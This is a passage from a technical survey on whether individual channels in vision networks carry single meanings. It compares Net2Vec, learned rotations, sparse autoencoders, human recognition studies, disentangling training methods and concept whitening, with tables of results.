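| VGG16 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91, 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85, 0.84 |

The channel axes don't stand out in any of the five. The averages leave out the random directions, so they don't show how far the channels exceed random directions. The score also measures how consistent an effect is, not how large. Still, a direction can evidently influence many classes without lying along a channel axis.

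### Reading a concept from one filter or from many

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) started from a concept and looked for the channels that carry it, rather than starting from a channel and looking for what depends on it, as ablation does. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and used Broden's labelled images for two tasks. The first was to mark where a concept appears in an image, for 682 concepts, and the second was to decide whether it appears at all, for 1,189 concepts.

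For the first task, they treated each filter $k$ as on wherever its value $A_k$ exceeded the threshold $T_k$ that Network Dissection uses. They then learned a weight $w_k$ for each filter and marked the positions where

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}(A_k > T_k) > 0$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the filter is on and 0 when it is off. Giving all the weight to one filter reproduces the single-filter method, so the two methods are directly comparable. The second task used a weighted sum of each filter's average value over the image. The table shows how often the learned weighting did at least as well as the best single filter on new images.

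| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking where the concept is | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Deciding whether it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Most of the exceptions were either very small objects or concepts whose weights overfitted because they had few training examples. Gains reached fourfold for some colours. In many pictures of dogs or trains, the best single filter never reached its threshold anywhere on the object.

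To find out how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only those with the largest weights and learned new weights for them. In conv5, which has 256 filters, marking where a concept appears in an image worked best with about 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Deciding whether a concept was present took about 15 filters for scenes and up to about 50 for most other types. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a version of Net2Vec with 16 filters, the same number as for objects, as one of its baselines.

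These results count against the idea that one channel is enough for each concept. They are weaker evidence about whether the channel axes are special, because Fong and Vedaldi did not report the same tests on random axes. For the second task, a readout from all the filters would work equally well after any rotation, so the number of axes needed is more informative than the full readout's accuracy. If 15 channels are enough for a scene but a rotated layer needs nearly all of its 256 axes, the scene's representation is partly aligned with the channel axes, even though no single channel captures it. The missing control is a readout from 15 random axes, which would show how much accuracy drops after rotation.

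Some filters were also the best match for several concepts. About 15 per cent of the filters in conv1 were the best single filter for at least 20 concepts on the first task and at least 30 on the second, while many filters in most layers were not the best for any. Some sharing was inevitable, because conv1 has only 64 filters and every concept had to have a best one, an average of 10.7 concepts per filter on the first task. Sharing also doesn't always mean that a filter is polysemantic. Filter 66 in conv5 was the best for sheep, horses and cows, and seems to respond to the torso of a grazing animal, which all three share.

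## Whether a searched-for basis beats the channels

Channels describe a layer better than random axes do, but random axes are easy to beat, and some other set of directions might be better than the channels. Fong and Vedaldi found combinations of filters that usually matched or beat the best single filter, but they learned each combination from labelled images, one concept at a time. A fuller test is to search for a whole set of directions without labels, then score it against the channels.

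### Searching for a better rotation

The simplest search only rotates the axes, so their number stays the same and they remain perpendicular. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou et al., 2023) bases such a search on the fact that many concepts exclude each other. Suppose a layer has axes for "car", "plane", "sky", "red" and "white". At a position on a red car, only the "car" and "red" axes should respond. If axes match concepts, then only a few should respond at each position, and a program can search for such sparse responses without labels for the axes.

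The program records the activation vector $x_p$ at each position $p$ in a set of unlabelled images. It takes a reading along each axis $w_i$ and uses a sigmoid to turn the reading into a response between 0 and 1:

$$y_{p,i} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{w_i \cdot x_p - b_i}{m_i}\right)$$

The learned threshold $b_i$ sets the point at which the axis switches on, and $m_i$ sets how gradually it does so. The main part of the objective is the entropy of the responses at each position, averaged over all positions:

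$$q_{p,i} = \frac{y_{p,i}}{\sum_j y_{p,j}}, \qquad L_{\text{sparse}} = -\operatorname*{mean}_p \sum_i q_{p,i}\log_2 q_{p,i}$$

Entropy is zero if only one axis responds and rises as the response spreads over more axes. If we apply a threshold of 5 to the earlier wheel and fur readings, so that each response is either fully on or fully off, a tyre and a dog's back each activate one channel, and the entropy is zero for both. On the rotated axes p and q, the tyre activates only p, but the dog's back activates both, which gives an entropy of 1. Minimising entropy therefore favours the channels over p and q.

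Low entropy doesn't guarantee useful axes. Responses of 0.01 and 0.0001 have an entropy of only 0.08, although neither axis is on. Entropy would also be low if the same axis switched on at every position. The objective therefore includes a term that rewards at least one confident response at each position, and another that penalises axes that respond at too few positions. A final term favours a wide gap between on and off responses.

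Doumanoglou and colleagues started the search from the channel axes. They applied it to the last layer with a spatial map in four networks: ResNet18 and AlexNet trained on Places365, and VGG16 and GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. They found and labeled the axes using one part of Broden and scored them on another.

They counted detectors at every cut-off from 0 to 1, rather than only at Network Dissection's 0.04, and took the area under the resulting curve, which equals the sum of all the axes' IoUs. A second score counts each concept only once, so it sums the best IoU for each concept. If two axes match "dog" with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.2, and a third matches "bus" with 0.1, the first score is 0.6 and the second is 0.4.

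The learned axes had a clearly higher first score than the channels in both ResNet18 and VGG16. Their second score was also higher in ResNet18 but about the same in VGG16, so VGG16's gain on the first score came from several axes matching the same concepts. The learned axes also beat the channels in AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

Part of the gain may come from the thresholds rather than the directions. Each channel counted as on only for its highest 0.5 per cent of values, as in Network Dissection, while each learned axis had its own learned threshold. The fixed cutoff caps a channel's IoU for common concepts, but an axis with a lower threshold could cover the concept's whole area. A stricter comparison would learn thresholds for the channels too.

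Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared their axes with directions from a supervised method that trains one linear classifier for each labelled object or part. The supervised directions covered more distinct concepts, partly because there were more of them. But their total IoU was lower than that of the learned axes, and in VGG16 it was lower than even that of the channels. One possible reason is that the supervised method allows each concept only one direction, while a concept can lie along several, as the different views of a multifaceted channel might.

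Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that perpendicular axes suit concepts that are independent or exclude each other, but not concepts that occur together, such as "car" and "car door". Directions that match concepts better also don't necessarily play a larger role in the network. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, the learned directions in most cases did not affect classes more consistently than channels did.

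### Dictionaries with more directions than channels

If a layer represents more features than it has channels, the search has to allow more directions than channels. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning a dictionary of directions $d_i$ and describing each activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few of them:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is how strongly entry $i$ is active, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. A common form of the loss is

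$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activations, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The second term includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

The earlier mud example shows how the penalty can reveal a feature that has no channel. A patch of mud gives readings of 6 for wheel and 6 for fur. A dictionary with a separate mud direction, halfway between the two channel axes, can reconstruct the patch exactly as either 6 units of wheel and 6 of fur, with a penalty of 12λ, or 8.49 units of mud, with a penalty of 8.49λ. The penalty therefore favors the mud description, which is the correct one.

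However, the same penalty gives the wrong answer for a dog lying against a tyre, which produces readings of 10 and 10. The penalty is 20λ for wheel and fur together, but only 14.14λ for 14.14 units of mud. Sparsity is a good guide if features seldom occur together, but when they do, it can replace two real features with a single spurious one.

### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of GoogLeNet. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many directions as its layer had channels. Gorton took activations from ten positions in each training image. Most positions produce only small activations, often because they show background, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often.

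The study focuses on curve detectors, which are channels that respond to curved edges at a particular orientation. Earlier researchers had found a family of them in the layer mixed3b and measured their responses to artificial curves of different orientations and sizes. No channel in the family responded strongly to curves at certain orientations.

Gorton repeated the test on the learned directions. Some closely matched known curve-detecting channels, while others responded to curves at orientations between those the known channels detect. The network represented these intermediate orientations, but a list of what each channel detects would have left them out.

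It is less clear that the network contains separate detectors for these intermediate orientations. If two neighbouring channels each respond at half strength to a curve midway between their preferred orientations, their two values together identify the curve without a third detector. Orientation also varies continuously, so a larger dictionary might divide it more finely and find more "missing" detectors. Gorton examined what activates the learned directions, but did not test whether later layers use them.

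The autoencoders also split some polysemantic channels. Channel 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three directions, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the combined direction was an error and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the combined direction fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve directions rose. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that the number of meanings a channel seems to have depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

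Channel 44 in an earlier layer, conv2d1, had been difficult to classify. It split into detectors for changes in brightness at various angles, contrasts of colour and complicated striped patterns. A channel in mixed3b that preferred boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. In both cases, Gorton checked images from ten levels of activation, so the descriptions aren't based only on the strongest responses.

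GoogLeNet's later layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. To save computing time, Gorton first trained autoencoders on one branch at a time, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. Autoencoders later trained on the whole mixed3b layer showed that many features spread across branches. The feature most concentrated in the branch with 5-by-5 filters had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so they may be closer to single channels than most features in the layer.

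Gorton offers these cases as examples and believes they are typical, but did not score all the learned directions against all the channels. A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain something recognisable, so a fair comparison needs an equally large set of other directions.

Another control is to train the same kind of autoencoder on a network with random weights. On common aggregate scores, sparse autoencoders do almost as well on language models with random weights as on trained ones. Some directions from the trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but the average scores barely show this. The input may already have many sparse features that random weights preserve, or random weights may create or increase the overlap between features. Photographs also contain edges and curves, so recovering a recognisable pattern from a vision network doesn't by itself show that training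 put it there.

### What people can recognise

People can recognise a pattern without having a name for it, so human judgements avoid the limits of a fixed list of concepts. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023) measured how well people could predict the responses of 767 units in nine vision models. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

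The researchers expected that larger networks might have clearer units, because features would have less need to share units if there were more of them. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and included two trained on 400 million images. More than 1,900 people took part in the study.

With photographs as examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and no model scored higher than GoogLeNet. ConvNeXt and the transformers scored lower. The units of a WideResNet were no clearer, despite its extra channels. This doesn't rule out superposition as a cause of unclear units, since a larger network may also learn more features, but it counts against the idea that adding channels is enough to give each feature its own channel.

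The 80 per cent figure applies only to the easiest version of the task, in which one new image was among those that activate the unit most and the other among those that activate it least. Zimmermann and colleagues also used less extreme images for two of the models, and accuracy fell sharply even when the strong image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. People could therefore recognise what activates a unit most but had much less idea of how it responds to other images.

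Zimmermann and colleagues tested only the units. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues adapted the task to compare channels with learned directions. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, each with 80 channels and 80 matching directions. Each participant saw only channels or only directions and completed 40 trials.

They found the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations as sums of learned directions, with no negative numbers in the directions or their strengths. They preferred it to a sparse autoencoder because it is less sensitive to its settings. A sparse autoencoder can also learn directions with negative entries, and activations can't lie along those after a ReLU. For each channel, they took the 300 images that activated it most, factorised the layer's activations on those images into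 ten directions, and kept the one that was most often the strongest.

In the first experiment, people could sometimes succeed without recognising the pattern. If all the strong examples showed monkeys and none of the weak ones did, they could just pick the image with a monkey. The other two experiments reduced this problem by choosing weak examples from the same categories as the strong ones or from related categories.

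| Experiment | Network | Correct with channels | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The learned directions did significantly better each time. The differences look small partly because people get many answers right by guessing. If people either recognised the pattern or guessed, the second row implies that they recognised it in about 52 per cent of trials with channels and 70 per cent with learned directions.

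Colin and colleagues also checked that they had not replaced important channels with clearer but irrelevant directions. In ResNet50, small changes along the learned directions affected the network's output about as much as changes to the matching channels. In VGG16, changes along the learned directions had a slightly larger effect. People did better with learned directions from deeper layers than with those from earlier layers, but there was no significant trend across layers for channels.

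This is strong evidence that many channels mix patterns that another direction can separate, but weaker evidence that a complete dictionary would beat the complete set of channels. For each channel, the study found ten directions from the images that activated it most, then used only the most common one. If a channel responds to lipstick and wild boar, and the chosen direction responds only to lipstick, the direction's images are bound to look more alike than the channel's. Nobody has tested whether people would also recognise the other nine directions. Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries learned from a whole layer's activations to future work.

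They also measured how close the directions came to single channels. In a layer with $p$ channels, the score for a direction $d$ is

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1/\lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

where $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is the direction's length. The score is 1 if all the weight is on one channel and 0 if it is spread equally over all of them. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 channels, a direction spread equally over 100 channels would score 0.40, and a random direction with no negative weights would typically score about 0.22. The learned directions were therefore closer to the channel axes than random ones, but still well away from them.

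Colin and colleagues take ResNet50's lower score as a sign of more superposition, but features that fit within the layer without superposition would also lower the score if they didn't align with individual channels. People found the two networks' channels about equally clear but did better with ResNet50's learned directions than with VGG16's, so ranking the networks by their channels alone would have missed this difference.

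### The case for the channels

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had abandoned individual units too soon. Cammarata had helped write *Zoom In*, which made GoogLeNet's cat-and-car channel a standard example of polysemanticity. The essay attributes such channels to poor tools and flaws in the network's design rather than to superposition.

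On this account, the cat-and-car channel detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. This description has some predictive success. The channel also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* on Head Topics reports that round shapes inhibit the channel, and that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the channel still detects cats and cars.

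A shared shape would explain why these objects activate the same channel, and would make the combination less arbitrary than it seemed. There may be other such channels. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's report of more than a hundred GoogLeNet channels that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

Cammarata also reconsiders a circuit from *Zoom In* in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog channels. Under superposition, later channels should use that combination to recover the car, but Cammarata found none that did. This test is useful because it examines what the network does with a mixture, rather than relying only on whether the mixture looks strange to a person.

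Cammarata found almost no interpretable channels in the last layer of the original GoogLeNet. When the network was retrained at the same size and on the same data, but with changes that help deep layers learn, 99 to 100 per cent of the channels in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. Smaller networks had channels for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger ones had channels for particular kinds of car.

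If superposition were unavoidable whenever a network has more to represent than it has channels, the smaller versions should have combined more unrelated things. A network can also cope with limited space by using broader categories, but this loses distinctions, so clear channels in a small network don't show that nothing is missing. The share of interpretable channels also doesn't show whether a learned dictionary would describe the same layer better.

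These findings seem to conflict with those of Zimmermann and colleagues, who found no improvement in later designs, but the measures differ. Zimmermann's participants judged units from many layers after seeing a few examples, while Cammarata spent months studying channels and circuits with better tools. A channel might have one clear meaning that an expert can find but a newcomer can't see in nine photographs. Running both kinds of test on the retrained network would show how much of the gain comes from the network and how much from the observer.

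Evidence for native units has also come from language models. Arora and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through their neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in one model have a single role or a dominant one, although some are genuinely polysemantic. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. These results don't establish how clear a vision network's channels are.

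Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines "single meaning" too loosely, according to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* in IBTimes UK. The definition affects the count, since a label like "V shape" does little to show whether the network has seen a cat or a car.

Nanda also doubts that knowing some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete understanding, because the neuron may play a different role in combination with others. The filter that combined the wheel and fur channels to detect mud is a simple example.

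## Training each filter to carry one meaning, and what that leaves out

In an ordinary image classifier, any meaning a channel has is a by-product of learning to classify. Several groups have tried to give channels clear meanings deliberately, usually by adding a training objective that rewards each filter for responding to only one feature. Achieving this goal, called per-filter disentanglement, would make the channel axes privileged in the semantic sense, so nobody would have to search for a better basis.

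### Filters for animal parts

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted each filter in the top convolutional layers to respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head. They used no labels for parts. Their method compares a filter's map with a set of templates. A map with $n \times n$ positions has $n^2$ positive templates, one for each place where the part might be. The template for position $\mu$ has the value

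$$t_{ij} = \tau \max\left(1 - \frac{4\,\lVert (i,j) - \mu \rVert_1}{n},\; -1\right)$$

at position $(i,j)$. Here $\tau$ is a small positive constant, and the distance counts steps across plus steps up or down. In a 12-by-12 map, the template peaks at $\mu$, reaches zero three steps away and stays at $-\tau$ from six steps onwards. One negative template, for images without the part, is $-\tau$ everywhere.

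The fit between a map and a template is the sum, over all positions, of the map's value times the template's value. A map with a value of 1 at a cat's head and zero elsewhere has a fit of $\tau$ with the template for that position. If the map also has a value of 1 at the cat's legs, ten steps away, the fit drops to zero.

The training loss is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates, so it is low when each map clearly fits one template. Apart from a constant, the loss has two parts. One is low if the filter responds to only one category of image, and the other is low if it responds in only one place in an image. The program assigns each filter to the category that activates it most. The network also multiplies each map by its best positive template and sets negative values to zero, which removes any activation far from the peak.

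Zhang and colleagues scored each filter by how often its active area overlapped a labelled part with an IoU above 0.2, using the part that matched best. The table shows the average score and the classification accuracy on Pascal VOC, a collection of labelled photographs. The first three networks each had to recognise a single kind of animal, and the last three had to tell six kinds apart.

| Network and task | Part score, ordinary | Part score, with templates | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with templates |
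|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, one animal | 0.35 | 0.65 | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| VGG-M, one animal | 0.36 | 0.71 | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| VGG-16, one animal | 0.50 | 0.77 | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| VGG-S, six animals | 0.44 | 0.60 | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| VGG-M, six animals | 0.50 | 0.73 | 81.9% | 88.0% |
| VGG-16, six animals | 0.72 | 0.90 | 89.7% | 91.6% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose on the harder task because clearer filters early in training made later learning easier. The convolutional layer they added to the modified networks, which the ordinary ones seem to have lacked, may also explain the rise.

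The part scores probably overstate the gain in clarity. The templates had already removed stray activations from the maps used for scoring, which may account for some of the improvement. The test for each filter also used only images of its own category, so a cat-head filter's score would not drop if it also responded to car fronts.

The method restricts what a filter can represent. Most of the filters ended up responding to animals' heads and ignoring the rest of the body. The loss discourages filters for textures such as fur, because a texture covers many positions at once, and filters for parts that several categories share, such as wheels. Zhang and colleagues left both kinds of filter to future work. They did not test ResNets, because residual connections usually mix the patterns of several filters in one map.

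### Filters for whole classes

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, assigned the filters in the last convolutional layer to classes instead of parts. They used a table of gates, $G$, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pair of class and filter. In some passes through the training data, the network multiplies each filter's map by the gate for the image's true class. If the image shows a plane, only the filters assigned to planes can then contribute to the answer. In the other passes, the network runs without gates. Together, the two kinds of pass minimise

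$$L = \text{CE}(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda_1\,\text{CE}(y, \hat{y}^G) + \lambda_2\, d(\lVert G \rVert_1, g)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong answers. It applies first to the answer without gates, $\hat{y}$, and then to the answer with them, $\hat{y}^G$. The last term penalises the gates if their total exceeds a limit $g$. Every filter must have a gate of 1 for at least one class, but similar classes can share a filter, and the number of filters per class isn't fixed. After training, the network has to work without the gates, because using them requires knowing the correct answer.

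On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 trained this way was 91.9 per cent accurate, compared with 91.7 per cent for an ordinary one. The average mutual information between a filter and its best-matching class rose from 0.11 to 0.16. When Liang and colleagues removed the filters assigned to planes, the modified network could no longer recognise planes, whereas an ordinary network still could after losing the tenth of its filters that planes activated most.

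The accuracy of a ResNet18 on ImageNet fell from 69.8 to 67.8 per cent. Its last layer has 512 filters for 1,000 classes, so not every class can have its own filter. The gates there summed to about 1.6 per filter, compared with 1.0 on CIFAR-10.

Responding to one class is different from having one meaning. A filter that responded to cats' ears, paws and tails would be perfectly class-specific, although it detected three things. A filter that detected only wheels would count as mixed because it responded to both cars and trucks. Liang and colleagues found that the images their network misclassified often came from classes that share many features, such as cars and trucks.

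### Rotating the axes onto named concepts

Neither method gives the researcher a say in which concept each channel stands for. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, start from a list of concepts with example images for each, and turn the axes to match. Their module replaces a batch normalisation step and has two stages. The first stage whitens the activations:

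$$\psi(z) = W(z - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation vector and $\Sigma$ is the table of covariances between channels. After whitening, all channels have a mean of zero and the same spread, and no two are correlated. Whitened data remain whitened after any rotation, which leaves the second stage free to choose one. It looks for perpendicular axes $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that maximise

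$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j \cdot m_j$$

where $m_j$ is the average whitened vector for the examples of concept $j$. Training alternates between the two goals. The network mostly learns to classify, and after every 20 batches it adjusts the rotation using the concept examples.

Chen and colleagues put the module into four networks that already classified Places365 scenes, then trained each for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by −0.6 to +0.2 percentage points. Godfrey and colleagues had found that retraining could not make up for a random rotation before a ReLU, but they froze the earlier layers. In Chen and colleagues' networks, the earlier layers kept learning, so they could adapt to the new axes.

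The concepts also became easier to separate. In an ordinary ResNet18, images of different concepts were on average 0.94 times as similar to one another as images of the same concept. With the module, this ratio fell to 0.35. Training a network to classify the concepts on its first few axes, without whitening, lowered it only to 0.85. The new axes generally picked out their concepts better than the best single filter in an ordinary network or the directions that other methods found after training.

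Labelling an axis with a concept does not guarantee that the layer can represent that concept. In the second layer of ResNet18, the images with the highest values on the "aeroplane" axis had a white or grey object on a blue background. That pattern was the closest thing to an aeroplane that two layers could compute, so "aeroplane" would be a misleading label for it.

Perpendicular axes also suit some sets of concepts better than others. Chen and colleagues give the example of aeroplanes and sky, which tend to appear together. Suppose their average vectors have the same length and are 60 degrees apart. In the best pair of perpendicular axes, each axis is then 15 degrees from its concept's vector, and a typical aeroplane's reading on the sky axis is about a quarter of its reading on the aeroplane axis. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues suggest that each group of related concepts share a set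 of channels, but then each concept would no longer have its own channel.

The experiments also used few concepts. Most used three at a time, and the similarity test used seven. ResNet18 has 512 channels in its last stage, so naming seven axes leaves 505 unnamed. The method only requires each unnamed axis to be perpendicular to every other axis.

### Splitting channels after training

Hesse and colleagues' method loses no accuracy because it splits a channel without changing the network's output. Splitting the clock-and-cauliflower channel did not fully separate the two concepts, since an image synthesised for the clock copy still contained faint traces of cauliflower. The method needs class labels and separates only two concepts at a time. The additional channel that the network subtracts was close to zero for images of the two classes, but we can't tell from those images what else it carries.

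*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed both limits. It takes a unit's strongest activations, groups them by which units in the layer below caused them, and creates one subunit for each group. It needs no labels, and the data determine the number of groups. If some groups rely on a connection clearly more than the others, their subunits share its weight. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally. The subunits' weights add up to the original unit's weights, so no additional channel is needed.

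The main tests of the method used DINOv2, a vision transformer. A coherence score, which measures the similarity of the images that most activate a unit, rose from 36 to 65 per cent, and accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent. But the method treats each unit separately, so the subunits of different units may duplicate one another.

The exact match depends on adding the subunits together before the activation function. If two subunits have values of 5 and −2, the original channel has a value of 3, which a ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU to each subunit before adding them would give 5. The subunits can therefore have clearer meanings than the channel they replace, but they are not privileged in the architectural sense because the ReLU still acts on the original, mixed channel.

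### Does a network benefit from selective channels?

The results on CIFAR-10 and Pascal VOC might suggest that selective filters cost little or even help. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, the researchers tested this by rewarding or penalising selectivity during training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{CE}(y, \hat{y}) - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the class-selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues had used, averaged over the channels in each convolutional layer and then across layers. A positive $\alpha$ encourages selectivity, and a negative one discourages it.

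An ordinary ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 per cent. With $\alpha = -1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. With $\alpha = -3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every setting, down to about 25 per cent at $\alpha = 5$. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

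A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its class-selective directions off the channel axes instead of losing them. To check for this, the researchers searched each layer for the linear projection with the highest class selectivity. Overall, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so rotation alone doesn't explain the results. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where people most often look for meaningful channels, so the penalty may mainly have moved class information off the channels in those layers.

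The results are hard to reconcile with those of Liang and colleagues, who made the last layer of a ResNet20 more class-specific on the same dataset without losing accuracy. Their gates directly affected only that layer, while the selectivity reward applied to all the convolutional layers. But the reward had similar effects when it applied to only the first three or the last three. The gates also let training determine which filters the classes shared and how many each class got, and they were used in only a third of the training passes. This flexibility may matter more than the number of layers.

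Both studies measured selectivity for classes. A channel that detects wheels or fur can have a single clear meaning without being selective for a class. The experiments are therefore evidence against giving every filter its own class, but they provide little evidence about the drawbacks of giving every filter its own feature.

### A layer with 256 labels

Suppose one of these methods works perfectly, so every channel in a layer of 256 has a clear label. The 256 values at each position still contain everything the layer represents, but the labels may not account for all of it.

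Suppose also that the labels come from a procedure like Network Dissection's. For each channel, someone marks the highest 0.5 per cent of its values across a large set of images and names what the marked areas show. On average, 1.3 of the 256 channels then have a marked value at any given position. If the channels vary independently, no label applies at 28 per cent of positions, although the next layer still receives 256 numbers from each of them.

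The labels also leave out how strongly each channel responds. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how much of a channel's variance one could recover from knowing only whether it was above its threshold. The estimate assumes that whenever a channel is active, its values follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and few large ones.

| Positions where the channel is active | Share of its total activity above the threshold | Variance recovered |
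|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 14% |
| 20% | 12% | 28% |
| 5% | 33% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 50% |

In the first row, 97 per cent of the channel's activity lies below the threshold, where nobody looked when choosing the label. In the last row, the label covers every activation but still misses half of the variance because it leaves out how strong each one is. Real channels will follow other distributions. In CLIP's channel for part of Africa, medium values came from different content than the highest ones, so the part a label misses can have a different meaning.

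A second meaning can be lost even above the threshold. If half of a channel's marked area shows digital clocks and the other half cauliflowers, a list with one label per channel omits one of them. Goh and colleagues found that 18 per cent of the CLIP channels they sampled were polysemantic. At that rate, a layer of 256 channels would have about 46 polysemantic ones.

A label can also name the wrong aspect of what a channel responds to. Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365 and compared the labels of its conv5 units before and after. One unit's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls. In 96 of the 117 units whose labels changed, the old and new concepts had a similar shape, texture or colour. Those units may have responded to the shared feature all along, such as "white and streaky" for the dogs and waterfalls, and their labels may have depended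 on which things with that feature were common in the photographs.

Some features, like mud in the earlier example, have no channel of their own. Mud produces readings of 6 on the wheel and fur channels. With thresholds of 8, neither label would apply to it. Fong and Vedaldi found that about 16 filters worked best for marking where an object appears. Labeling those filters one at a time would not show what they represent together. When a layer has more features than channels, a list of one label per channel must leave some features out.

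Continuous properties cause a different problem. Suppose one channel responds to horizontal edges and another to vertical ones, and an edge at an angle $\theta$ with a contrast of 10 gives them values of $10\cos\theta$ and $10\sin\theta$. Values of 6 and 8 then mean an edge at about 53 degrees. Together the two channels specify every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, but their labels cover only 0 and 90. Adding a channel for 45 degrees would narrow the gaps between labeled angles but not close them, and GoogLeNet's family of curve detectors has similar gaps.

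Labeling each channel with one concept also leaves out combinations of concepts. After concept whitening, an image of a person in bed had high values on both the "person" axis and the "bed" axis. The two labels describe that image reasonably well, but they don't show whether later layers treat a person in bed as anything more than a person plus a bed. A layer of 256 channels has 32,640 pairs, and a later filter can respond to any of them, so finding out which pairs matter requires studying the later filters.

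### Measuring what is missing

One way to measure how much a description of a layer leaves out is to rebuild the layer's activations from it and compare them with the originals. Bağcı and colleagues score the match with $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the summed squared errors to the total squared distance of the original values from their mean. A perfect copy scores 100 per cent, and always guessing the mean scores zero. They also feed the rebuilt activations to the rest of the network and measure its accuracy, which shows whether the missing part mattered for the task.

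For each unit or direction, they also look for the single concept that best predicts its value and measure the correlation on new images, across the whole range of values and not just the highest. The table compares the original units in DINOv2's last layer with several other descriptions of the same layer. The sparse autoencoders have eight times as many directions as the layer has units, and differ from one another mainly in how they limit the number of active entries.

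| Description of the layer | Correlation with one concept | $R^2$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.10 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 0.11 | 48% | 77.6% |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 0.30 | 89% | 82.1% |
| Matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder | 0.32 | 90% | 82.9% |
| JumpReLU sparse autoencoder | 0.08 | over 99.9% | 84.3% |
| DUNE subunits | 0.34 | 100% | 84.3% |

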